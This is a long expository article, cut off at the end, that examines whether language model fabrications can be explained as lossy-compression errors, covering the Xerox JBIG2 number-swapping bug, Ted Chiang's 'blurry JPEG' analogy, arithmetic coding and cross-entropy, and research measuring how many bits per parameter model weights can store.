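# Lossy compression as an explanation of language model errors

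## The claim that fabrications are compression errors

A large language model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Such models sometimes produce fabrications, which are fluent, specific, false statements in the same tone as true ones. Much of the literature calls them hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a typical case. The company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong, and then three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday.

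One explanation for these errors comes from data compression, which means storing information in less space. On this account, training compresses an enormous body of text into a far smaller set of numbers and loses some of the detail, and the model produces fabrications where detail is missing. The writer Ted Chiang presented the idea to a general audience in 2023, beginning with the example of a faulty photocopier.

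### A copier that changed numbers

In compression, an encoder turns the original into a shorter form, and a decoder turns that form back into something a person can read, see or hear. Engineers measure the length of the shorter form in bits. One bit specifies one of two equally likely options, two bits specify one of four, and a birthday, with 365 options, takes about 8.5 bits.

Lossless compression lets the decoder restore the original exactly. It works because most files contain repetition. A row of 300 white dots, for example, can be stored as the colour and the number of dots. In lossy compression, the encoder permanently discards some information, so the decoder can restore only an approximation. Text files and programs usually need lossless compression, because one wrong character can ruin them. Lossy compression is adequate for photographs and music, where most people notice no difference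 until the file becomes very small.

In July 2013 a German construction company copied a floor plan on a Xerox machine. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but on the copy all three labels read 14.13. The computer scientist David Kriesel explained in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that the machine had replaced whole pieces of the picture. Character recognition was off, so the machine had not misread the digits.

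The machine saved each page in JBIG2, a format for black-and-white images. The encoder cuts the page into small patches, groups the patches that look alike, and stores one representative patch from each group. The decoder prints that representative wherever a member of the group appeared. If the matching is too loose, a 6 can end up in a group represented by an 8, and the decoder prints a clean, well-placed 8 instead. In one cost table that Kriesel checked, 65 had turned into 85.

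The copies had no smudges to warn the reader that a number was wrong. Kriesel caught the wrong areas only because a room labelled about 14 square metres was plainly bigger than its neighbour, labelled about 22. He caught the error in the cost table because the figures in such tables normally run in ascending order. Both times the clue was outside the number itself. A second machine was less consistent and produced a different set of errors in each of three scans of the same plan. The Independent's *You couldn't make it up* described a room whose stated area had changed from 14.13 to 17.42 square metres.

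JBIG2 has a lossless mode, in which the encoder also saves a small image of the difference between each patch and its representative, and the decoder uses this to restore the true shape. Xerox's software seems to have skipped that step, which is why Kriesel blamed a bug and not the format. Xerox's first fixes, released on 22 August 2013, turned pattern matching off altogether. They could not repair old scans, because those files no longer contained the original shapes. In March 2015 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security banned JBIG2 for archival use.

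### Chiang's blurry JPEG

Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, asked readers of The New Yorker to imagine that they were about to lose the internet for ever. They want to keep a copy of all the text on the web, but their private server has only one per cent of the space needed, which is too little for lossless compression. They write a lossy algorithm that uses almost unlimited computing power to find very subtle statistical regularities in the text, and it stores those in place of the words. Nobody can search the result for an exact quotation, so the readers add an interface that answers questions with the gist. Chiang thought this sounded a lot like ChatGPT, which he called a "blurry JPEG" of the web, after the common lossy format for photographs.

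In this comparison, fabrications are compression artifacts, the flaws left by lossy compression, such as the fuzz in a heavily compressed JPEG or the tinny sound of a low-bitrate MP3. They are harder to notice in a chatbot's answer because the text is still grammatical. As with the copier, readers have to compare the output with the original to find the error, and here the original is the web or what they already know. Chiang reasoned that if 99 per cent of the original is gone, it should be no surprise that the program invents much of what it writes.

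That last step needs more support. Chiang's ratio of a hundred to one comes from the thought experiment, and he did not measure it in any model. Shrinkage alone also does not prove that content was lost. His essay mentions a one-gigabyte snapshot of Wikipedia that the latest winner of a compression prize had reduced to 115 megabytes without losing a character.

The copier and the JPEG also differ in the kind of error they produce. An image program that has lost a dot can fill the hole with the average of the dots around it. Chiang saw the same interpolation when ChatGPT describes losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. Averaged dots look blurred, whereas the copier replaced one number with another that was whole and sharp, which is closer to what a chatbot does when it gives a wrong birthday. The copier is a worse match in one respect, because it lost detail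 through a bug when it could have kept it, while Chiang's imaginary server loses detail for lack of space.

Chiang argued that paraphrase is an acceptable kind of blur that makes ChatGPT seem to understand its material. He thought its poor arithmetic contradicted that impression. He was unsure whether engineers could get rid of the fabrication and keep the paraphrase. Because a JPEG gets worse each time someone resaves it, he expected OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output out of the training text for its next model. He said the analogy would no longer apply if models began to write text as good as the text they had learned from.

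The programmer Simon Willison (2025) credited Chiang when he described a language model as a "lossy encyclopedia". He advised users to learn which questions a compressed summary can answer and which depend on the lost detail. His example was a complaint that a model could not write the starting files for a project that combined a particular operating system, circuit board and display driver. He recommended giving the model a correct example to work from instead of expecting it to have such specifics stored. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), a study that compares 75 models with publicly available weights, applies the idea of compression to training itself and describes models as becoming optimally compressed for prediction during pretraining.

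### Five claims in one

To test the comparison, we have to identify which parts of a language model correspond to the encoder, the compressed file and the decoder. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, or parameters, are a large set of adjustable numbers that hold everything the model learns in training.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model processes text from books, web pages and code, which *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) puts at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model continues text. It may respond to a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in the training text. Post-training uses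 example answers, human ratings or other rewards to turn the model into an assistant.

In the compression account, pretraining is the encoder, the weights are the compressed file, and the process that generates an answer is the decoder. The analogy is imperfect because a JPEG decoder has a definite picture to restore, while people ask chatbots about things that were not in the training text. Still, it is precise enough to break the account into five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

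1. Prediction is compression. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token. The account needs this skill to be the same thing as writing the text in fewer bits, and not merely to resemble it.

2. The weights hold less than the text. If they had room for everything, no detail would need to go. This is a question of counting: how many bits the training text contains once an encoder has removed its repetitions, and how many bits the weights can store.

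3. What goes missing is rare detail. A loss could fall evenly on everything, grammar and famous facts included. Chatbots spell well and know the capital of France, so the account needs the loss to fall on facts that the text mentions only once or twice. It follows that errors should become more common as mentions become fewer.

4. The model fills the gap with something plausible. Lost detail might equally well produce a blank, gibberish or an admission of ignorance. The account has to explain why a precise date comes out instead.

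5. This accounts for the errors that models make. The other four claims could all be true while most fabrications had some other source. OpenAI, for instance, puts much of the blame on training and tests that reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty.

Suppose Kalai's birthday appeared on one page of the training text. On the compression account, storing the date would take about 8.5 bits of the model's limited capacity and help it predict almost nothing else. Pretraining uses those bits for something more useful, so the date is lost. The model still learns from thousands of other pages that a question about a birthday calls for a day and a month. When asked for Kalai's birthday, it therefore gives a day and a month even though it hasn't stored the date.

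But the chatbot would have behaved the same way if no page had given the date. A single wrong answer cannot show whether the model lost a fact or was never trained on it. To tell which happened, an experimenter has to know what the training text contained.

The Xerox copier is evidence for only one of the five claims, the one about filling gaps. It shows that lossy compression can produce sharp, specific, false content with no visible sign of damage. It doesn't show whether a language model loses detail, how much it loses, or what kind.

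### A strong form and a narrow form

People who accept that compression causes fabrications disagree about how many of them it causes. Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026), in *Do You Remember?*, go furthest. They propose a single theory for language models, image generators and human memory: in each, compression discards information, and whatever reconstructs the original has to guess at the rest. A language model compresses its training text into weights and decompresses it when it generates tokens, and its factual errors are the filler. Their formula is

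fabrication ∝ F × (1 − C)

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". F is what they call decompression freedom, the number of different outputs that would all be consistent with what the compressed form still contains. They call C the compression loss, which is a confusing name, because they define it as the information that the original and its compressed form share. A high C therefore means that little has gone, and for the formula to make sense C has to run from 0 to 1. The quantity 1 − C is then the share that compression has destroyed. If nothing has gone, the formula gives no fabrication at all. Fabrication also falls as F falls, and the three researchers expect it to be minimal when only one output is possible.

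Yu and colleagues predict the most errors on rare tokens, since training gives them the weakest signal, and they point out that models do make more errors on rarely mentioned topics. They think fabrication can be reduced only by losing less information, through more parameters or better encoding, or by giving the decoder less freedom, for example by letting the model look up documents before it answers. They argue that post-training on human ratings and checking facts after the model answers treat "symptoms, not causes". On this view, any system that compresses and decompresses information will fabricate, and engineers can manage the problem but not remove it.

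This theory has little support so far. Yu and colleagues present the formula as a hypothesis, and their paper is mainly about an artificial memory for images, which they built and tested with pictures of faces and skin. Those experiments tested what an image memory can restore, but didn't measure how often a language model states a falsehood or whether that rate follows F and C.

The narrow form of the claim is much weaker. It holds that compression causes some share of fabrications, and that the size of this share has to be measured. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) treats lossy recall of facts a model has seen as one cause of error, separable from ignorance of facts it has never seen, and calls its result "not a complete theory of hallucination". *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) likewise traces fabrications to several stages, namely pretraining, post-training,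 and inference, when the finished model answers.

If a developer gives a model many more weights and trains it on the same text, both forms of the claim predict better recall of the facts in that text, but only the strong form predicts that fabrication as a whole will shrink in proportion. If lost detail is the whole cause of fabrication, as in the strong form, then teaching a model to say "I don't know" during post-training hides the problem without removing its cause. Yet a model that recalls few facts can still decline to answer, and OpenAI concludes from this that fabrications are not inevitable. The narrow form is compatible with that conclusion, because it uses compression to explain only why a fact is missing, not why the model states something false instead.

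## How predicting text compresses it without loss

The claim that prediction is compression has firmer support than the other four because it is a mathematical result. It goes back to Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in 1948. The better a program predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to encode that text with it, and the number of bits can be calculated exactly from the predictions. But this result is about lossless compression, and the compression account of fabrications depends on lossy compression.

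### How many bits an event costs

A weather station that reports each day's weather in bits could use two bits a day to distinguish sun, cloud, rain and snow. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the station can lower the average to 1.75 bits a day by using shorter codewords for more common weather: 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends.

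The codeword for an event of probability p is log2(1/p) bits long, so it gains one bit each time the probability halves. The average codeword length is the entropy of the source. Shannon's source coding theorem shows that no lossless code can have a lower average, and that over long messages a code can come arbitrarily close to the entropy.

The saving depends on having the right probabilities. In a place where all four kinds of weather are equally common, the same codewords would take 2.25 bits a day on average, although 2 would be enough. The extra quarter of a bit comes from using inaccurate probabilities. Information theorists call this excess the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero only when the predicted probabilities match the real ones.

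### Arithmetic coding on three words

The weather probabilities each gave a whole number of bits, but a language model's probabilities rarely do. A token with a probability of 0.9 should take only 0.15 bits, but a code with a separate codeword for every token has to use at least one. Arithmetic coding, which Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco developed in the 1970s, avoids this minimum by encoding the whole text as a single number between 0 and 1.

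Suppose the text is "the cat sat", and each word is one token. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first words, in a fixed order, giving each a share equal to its probability. If the model gives "a" a probability of 0.3, "the" 0.5 and all other words together 0.2, the share of "the" runs from 0.3 to 0.8, and the encoder keeps that part.

The model now predicts the word after "the". Suppose "cat" comes first in the order, with a probability of 0.2. It gets the lowest fifth of the current interval, from 0.3 to 0.4. After "the cat", the model gives "ran" a probability of 0.25, "sat" 0.5 and everything else 0.25, in that order, so "sat" gets the middle half of the interval for "cat".

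| Word | Probability | Interval after this word |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| cat | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| sat | 0.5 | 0.325 to 0.375 |

Any number in the last interval identifies the three words, and the encoder picks the one that takes the fewest bits to write. Each bit halves a range that starts as 0 to 1. A 0 selects the lower half and a 1 selects the upper half. The bits 0, 1, 0, 1 narrow the range to 0.3125–0.375, which still extends below 0.325, where the interval for "the cat sat" starts. Another 1 narrows it to 0.34375–0.375, which lies entirely inside that interval, so the compressed text is 01011. The same words take 88 bits when stored in the usual way, at eight bits a character.

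The decoder needs the same model. It reads 01011 as the number 0.34375, which falls between 0.3 and 0.8, so the first word is "the". It then runs the model on "the", obtains the same division as the encoder, and finds the number in the share of "cat". A third round gives "sat". (In practice the encoder also has to mark where the text ends.)

The final interval is 0.05 wide (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5), which is the probability the model gives to the whole text. The ideal code length is log2(1/0.05), or 4.32 bits, and the encoder rounded it up to five. This rounding adds at most two bits, according to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026). The encoder rounds only once for the whole text, so the extra length is negligible for a book.

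### The training loss is a file size

Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, we can also work out the 4.32 bits word by word: 1 bit for "the", 2.32 for "cat" and 1 for "sat". For a text of any length,

code length = sum over all tokens of log2(1 / probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Pretraining minimises the number of bits needed to encode the training text using the model's predictions. Developers call the average per token the cross-entropy loss. Their software usually computes it with natural logarithms instead of base 2, which changes only the unit. *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) concludes that standard language model training already optimises for maximum compression. If a developer lowers the loss by a tenth of a bit per token, the compressed version of a trillion-token text shrinks by 12.5 gigabytes.

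The loss never reaches zero on ordinary text, because even a perfect model of English couldn't always predict which of two good synonyms a writer will choose. The loss is the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and training can reduce only the divergence.

A compressor can also be converted into a predictor by using its code lengths, since a shorter code implicitly gives a text a higher probability. When Delétang and colleagues used the compression program gzip this way to continue a Wikipedia article, it produced jumbled letters. Mazor and colleagues proved that the conversion works for any compressor whose codes preserve the alphabetical order of the texts. For compressors without that property, it can fail badly if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers widely believe. The compression account needs only the conversion from predictor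 to compressor, which arithmetic coding provides for any language model.

### What happens when the weights count

Delétang and colleagues tested the idea on one-gigabyte collections of text, images and sound. They used Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Google DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022), both trained mainly on text. According to the paper's abstract, Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters compressed small greyscale patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, against 58.5 per cent for the image format PNG. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. The paper's detailed results give worse figures for Chinchilla, 48.0 per cent for images and 21.0 per cent for speech, but it still beats both formats.

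The audio result now looks like weak evidence of a general ability to compress data. The recordings in that test had only eight bits per sample, much coarser than a CD. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, tried Llama 2 on twelve sets of recordings, most of them at or near CD quality, and FLAC compressed eleven of the sets better. Models they trained on audio compressed better than FLAC at 16 bits per sample, by 18 per cent on average, but worse at 24.

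The models should do best on text, but their results there depend on what one counts. The table shows the size of a gigabyte of Wikipedia after compression. LZMA2 is related to gzip but compresses better, and a transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models.

| Compressor | Compressed text alone | Compressed text plus weights |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
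| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Llama 2 compressed the text to less than a tenth of its size, but the decoder also needs Llama 2, whose weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending both the compressed text and the model would take fourteen times as much data as sending the original text.

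It makes sense to count the weights, because otherwise someone could build the whole text into the decoder and send a single bit that means "print it". Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so some of its success on the first measure may come from text it had already stored. The small transformer had trained on the first tenth of the same file, but it has so few weights that counting them hardly changes its result, and it still beats LZMA2.

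Smaller models have since come close to these rates. In *Nacrith*, Tacconelli (2026) combined a model of 135 million parameters with several simple predictors and compressed 100 megabytes of Wikipedia to 11.74 per cent of its original size. However, the model's weights alone would take up 270 megabytes at two bytes per parameter.

### Sending the weights or sending the training program

Delétang and colleagues' stricter measure is a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the model's weights and then the text encoded using them. A large model reduces the total size only if the text is long enough for the savings to exceed the size of the weights. For models with billions of parameters, Delétang and colleagues put that length at terabytes of text or more.

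A prequential code avoids sending the model's weights. Sender and receiver start with the same training program and the same untrained model. The sender encodes the first stretch of text with the untrained model, which predicts badly, so this stretch takes many bits. The receiver decodes it, and both sides train their copies on it. They now have identical, slightly better models, and the sender uses the new one to encode the next stretch. By the end, the receiver has the whole text and a trained model, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that no weights were sent. The total code length is the bits for the text plus those for the training program, which is tiny compared with billions of weights.

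Whether a model compresses its data can depend on whether a two-part or a prequential code is used. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares the two on image labels. In one task, the receiver has 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits and needs to learn which digit each one shows. Sending the labels without a model takes 199,000 bits. A two-part code with ordinary 32-bit weights takes more than 8.6 million bits, while a prequential code takes 4,100. On a harder set of small colour photographs, compared with sending the labels without a model, the two-part code is more than 2,500 times as long and the prequential code about a quarter as long.

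The same holds for text. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that a transformer-based method compresses Wikipedia to 0.85 bits per byte, about 11 per cent of its original size, while gzip compresses it to 2.58, about 32 per cent. The programmer Fabrice Bellard, whose work the paper cites, trains the model only on the text he is compressing, so his decoder needs no finished weights. By this measure a transformer does compress Wikipedia, while by the two-part measure, which also counts the model's weights, Llama 2 expands it fourteenfold.

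Pretraining closely resembles the prequential procedure. If a developer uses each passage only once, the model always predicts it before learning from it, and the losses add up to the length of a prequential code for the entire training text. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use this to estimate how much a model has learned. Suppose a run covers a million tokens at an average loss of 4 bits per token, and the loss has fallen to 3 bits by the end. The prequential code is 4 million bits long, but at the final loss the same number of tokens would take 3 million. The difference of 1 million bits is a rough estimate of how much information the run put into the model's weights. On a graph of the loss, it is the area between the curve and its final level. It does not measure how much information the weights could hold.

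Yang and colleagues proved a version of this idea for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. Language models don't fit their training text that closely, so the area remains a rule of thumb for them.

Counting the program as part of the code leads to an older idea, the Kolmogorov complexity of a text, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that combines every predictor anyone could program and halves a program's influence for each extra bit of its length. It encodes any text in at most the number of bits any single predictor would need, plus the length of that predictor's program. Nobody can run it, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finzi and colleagues object that such theories also assume unlimited computing power. For example, the output of a good random-number program has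 a very short description, but no practical model could find it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) brings the theory closer to practice with two-part codes for transformers.

### Models that compress better also know more

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether training for compression teaches a model about facts or only about spelling and style. They measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed for recent web pages, program code and mathematics papers, and compared these figures with the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They chose new text so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it.

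The correlation between scores and the number of bits was −0.93, where −1 would mean that scores fall in a perfectly straight line as the number of bits rises. Within each of the three subjects it was about −0.95, and for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it was −0.951. The TriviaQA result is the most relevant to fabrication because it links better compression of web text to better recall of facts.

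The link weakened considerably when Huang and colleagues compared scores in one subject with compression of text from another. They left three Qwen models out of the mathematics comparison because their training data seemed to include the test material.

Later work has questioned whether the relationship is linear more than whether it exists. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested newer programming models on several languages and kinds of task. A logarithmic curve fitted their results with about half the error of a straight line (0.057 against 0.115). They suggested that the earlier study had covered only the end of the curve, where it looks straight. Other researchers have built on the relationship. *Information Capacity* (2025) rates models by how well they compress for the computing power they use, and *Agentic System as Compressor*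 (2026) extends the measure to models that use tools.

None of this shows how often a model fabricates, because these scores count correct answers and do not separate invented answers from refusals.

### The bits that a chatbot never receives

Arithmetic coding restores a text exactly even when the model predicts it badly. In the example, the model gave "cat" a probability of only 0.2, but the decoder still recovered the word because the file contained enough bits to pick it out from the alternatives. These correction bits fix every wrong guess, and a worse model needs more of them.

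A chatbot has the model but no file of correction bits. When someone asks it a question, no encoder that has seen the right answer sends bits to guide it to that answer. In lossless compression, the correction bits are the compressed text and the weights are part of the decoder, whereas Chiang treated the weights alone as the compressed text. Both descriptions can be right, because a model with its correction bits is a lossless compressor, but without them it can reproduce only what its weights make probable.

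Suppose a biography in the training text gives a woman's year of birth as 1947. When the finished model reaches that point, it gives 1950 a probability of 1/4 and each of 24 other years, including 1947, a probability of 1/32. (For simplicity, each year is one token.)

A lossless decoder receives log2(32) = 5 bits for the year and prints 1947. It will do so every time.

A chatbot that samples picks each year in proportion to its probability. It answers 1947 about once in 32 tries and 1950 eight times as often. Sampling is closely related to decoding, as Mazor and colleagues' proof shows. They turn a compressor into a predictor by feeding its decoder random bits. Five coin tosses match a particular five-bit code about once in 32 tries, so a chatbot that samples behaves like a decoder that gets coin tosses instead of the file.

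Many chatbots can also run in a mode that always picks the most likely token. For this woman, the answer would then be 1950 every time, which is wrong. Over many people for whom the model's probabilities are accurate, picking the most likely year is right for one person in four, while sampling is right only about one time in twelve. Always picking the most likely token therefore removes some errors and makes the rest consistent, which can make them harder to notice. The three different wrong birthdays that a chatbot gave for Adam Tauman Kalai look like the result of sampling. If it had always picked the most likely date, it would probably have repeated a single wrong one.

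Chatbots have gone through post-training, which changes their probabilities. Huang and colleagues left them out because post-trained models no longer predict arbitrary text well enough to serve as general compressors. The exact link between loss and file size therefore applies directly to a model at the end of pretraining, but only indirectly to a chatbot.

Most missing bits do no harm. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) observe in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that people who use a chatbot want a good answer rather than a particular string of words. In the file for a biography, some correction bits specify the birth year and many others specify the wording, such as whether the author wrote "began" or "started". Only a different year would make the sentence false, but arithmetic coding treats both kinds of bits alike, so a model's average loss reveals little about how many of the missing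 bits concern facts.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested whether a small model could improve its answers with a few bits of information from a larger one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, attempted problems in mathematics, science and programming. It then asked the larger Claude Opus 4.5 ten yes-or-no questions about each attempt, receiving ten bits in total, and revised its solution. On the easier tests, Haiku then solved between 23 and 72 per cent of the problems that it had first failed but Opus could solve. On the harder tests, it solved between 7 and 38 per cent of such problems.

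These figures overstate what the bits contributed. In a control experiment, Haiku answered its own questions, so it received no outside information. It did almost as well as it had with Opus's answers, and slightly better on two of the eight tests. The largest advantage from Opus's answers was about nine percentage points, in geometry. Much of the improvement must have come from the extra reasoning. Reasoning can help with a geometry problem, whose solution follows from the question, but it cannot recover a birth year unless something else the model has stored narrows down the date.

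## How much of the training text fits in the weights

The compression account's second claim is that the weights have too little room for the training text. To check it, we have to measure both the capacity of the weights and the size of the text. The file size of the weights is only an upper limit on how much they store, because developers usually keep each parameter in 16 bits and much of that space may hold nothing about the text.

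### Measuring capacity with random data

A model's capacity is the most information about its training data that it can store, usually measured in bits per parameter. Ordinary text is a poor test of capacity, because a model that predicts a sentence well may have stored it or may know enough English to guess it. Knowing English doesn't help a model predict random text, so if a trained model does so better than chance, its weights must hold information about that particular text.

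Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode each sequence using the model's predictions. If a sequence now takes 104 bits, for example, the other 600 must be in the weights.

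The researchers then repeated the training with more and more sequences. At first a model stored almost everything, so the total stored rose with the amount of data. It eventually levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, this was about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences. Capacity grew in proportion to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

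The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the size of each weight added only 9 per cent. Morris and colleagues treat their figures as lower limits, because training doesn't necessarily find the best possible weights.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured factual knowledge rather than memory for random strings, using short biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. The date takes 16 bits, because the program chose from 67,200 dates, and the employer takes 8. All six attributes together take 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but this added no bits because the employer determined it.

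Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on facts about people until each fact had appeared 1,000 times, usually in different words. The best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The result was similar for deep and shallow models and for several common designs. After extra training on questions about half of the people, the models could answer questions about the other half, so they had learned more than strings of words.

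### Why the measurements differ

The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits comes partly from what each method counts. In random text, every token counts towards the total. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the tokens that state a fact, although the model also has to learn the sentences around them.

The amount of repetition differs too. When Allen-Zhu and Li presented each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, enough to present every sequence in a set of 36,000 more than 50,000 times. Neither study shows how much of the gap comes from repetition rather than the data or the counting method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from their factual knowledge, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

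Other training methods give results well outside that range. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. They also used strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training. Both make it harder to store arbitrary data.

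*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the random-text method to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The table shows some of the results for a model with 2.2 million parameters. The model's attention layers carry information from one token to another, and its feed-forward layers process each token separately.

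| Trained part | Parameters trained | Bits per parameter after 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter after 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Large adapter on all layers | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Small adapter on feed-forward layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Small adapter on attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |

The two small adapters have almost the same number of parameters, but the one on the feed-forward layers stored one and a half times as much. In another test, Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a model with random, untrained weights. It stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's outputs were too weak to make any token very probable. When they let training adjust one more number, which scaled those outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter. Measured capacity therefore depends on both the model and how it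 is trained, so 3.6 bits per parameter is not a universal value.

The true limit may be higher. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier researchers trained their models too briefly and with too little tuning. They presented each fact up to 40,000 times and looked for the smallest model that could learn a whole set of random facts. The width needed (how many numbers the model uses to represent a token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each fixed increase in width multiplied the number of facts the model could learn by the same factor.

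This does not mean that a few parameters can hold unlimited facts. The largest set had 49,920 facts, and the models also had a table with a row of parameters for every entity, so the table grew with the sets. A parameter stored in 16 bits also can't hold more than 16 bits of information.

### What a model does when it is full

With ordinary text, Morris and colleagues had to separate memorisation from generalisation. They compared the trained model with a reference model that had learned from much more text. If the trained model needs fewer bits to encode a passage than the reference model does, they count the difference as memorisation of that passage. Generalisation is what a model can predict from wider patterns. For example, a model that can calculate 2 to the power of 100 doesn't need to store the 31-digit answer when it appears in a training text.

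Morris and colleagues trained models on web text in sets of increasing size. When a set was small, the model memorised it. As the set approached the model's capacity, its predictions of new text got worse, then improved quickly once the set exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model without room for each passage has to share information between them, and so learns general patterns. When the sets were very large and free of duplicates, the models reproduced training passages no more often than passages outside the training set, and the reproductions that remained came from generalisation.

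In these experiments, the models replaced the details of individual passages with patterns common to many. This result is more useful to the compression account than the capacity figure, because if a full model simply dropped some passages and kept others whole, we would have no reason to expect it to produce plausible substitutes for the missing ones.

But limited capacity is only one reason a model learns general patterns instead of memorising examples. Song and Ye trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorise all the training examples, yet learned the general rule without memorising them first. Song and Ye explain this by comparing how quickly a model memorises with how quickly it learns the rule. Larger models memorise faster, so they tend to memorise first, while smaller models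 can learn the rule sooner.

### Fifteen trillion tokens and 3.6 gigabytes

Morris and colleagues give the example of the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 (2024), which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

The compressed size of the text depends on how well a model predicts it. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, report a perplexity of 7.81 on Wikipedia text for a related model with 3 billion parameters. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token, so this is a loss of 2.97 bits per token. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens take 44.5 trillion bits, or about 5,600 gigabytes.

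| Quantity | Bits | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for facts | 2 per parameter | 2 |
| Capacity for random text | 3.6 per parameter | 3.6 |
| File of weights | 16 per parameter | 16 |
| Training text after compression | 2.97 per token | 5,600 |
| Training text as a list of token numbers | 15 to 17 per token | 28,000 to 32,000 |

Morris and colleagues put the training text at around 7 terabytes (7,000 gigabytes) on disk, but that is only 3.7 bits per token. Recent models have vocabularies of 32,000 to 152,000 tokens, so recording each token without compression takes 15 to 17 bits. The 7-terabyte figure is plausible only if the text has already been compressed very well.

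Even after compression, the text is about 1,500 times as large as the model's capacity, which amounts to one bit for every 520 tokens. This model has room for less than a tenth of one per cent of the compressed text, compared with one per cent of the web for Chiang's imaginary server.

The loss was measured on Wikipedia, and web pages and code may be easier or harder to predict, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value. Even if the true loss were half as high and all 16 bits of each parameter stored training text, the compressed text would still be about 170 times too large to fit. The weights cannot contain all of the training text word for word, so they are a lossy record of it.

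### Room for facts

A model can lose the wording of a page and still keep every fact on it. At 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can store 16 billion bits of facts. That would be enough to store all the facts except names for about 336 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people.

Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If so, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all of it. This rough estimate assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. In a 2024 study discussed by Basareh and colleagues, Lu and others estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a large public database of facts. The two estimates cover different collections of facts. Lu's group also based its estimate on 50 to 200 passes through the data, although recall was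 still improving at up to 1,000 passes.

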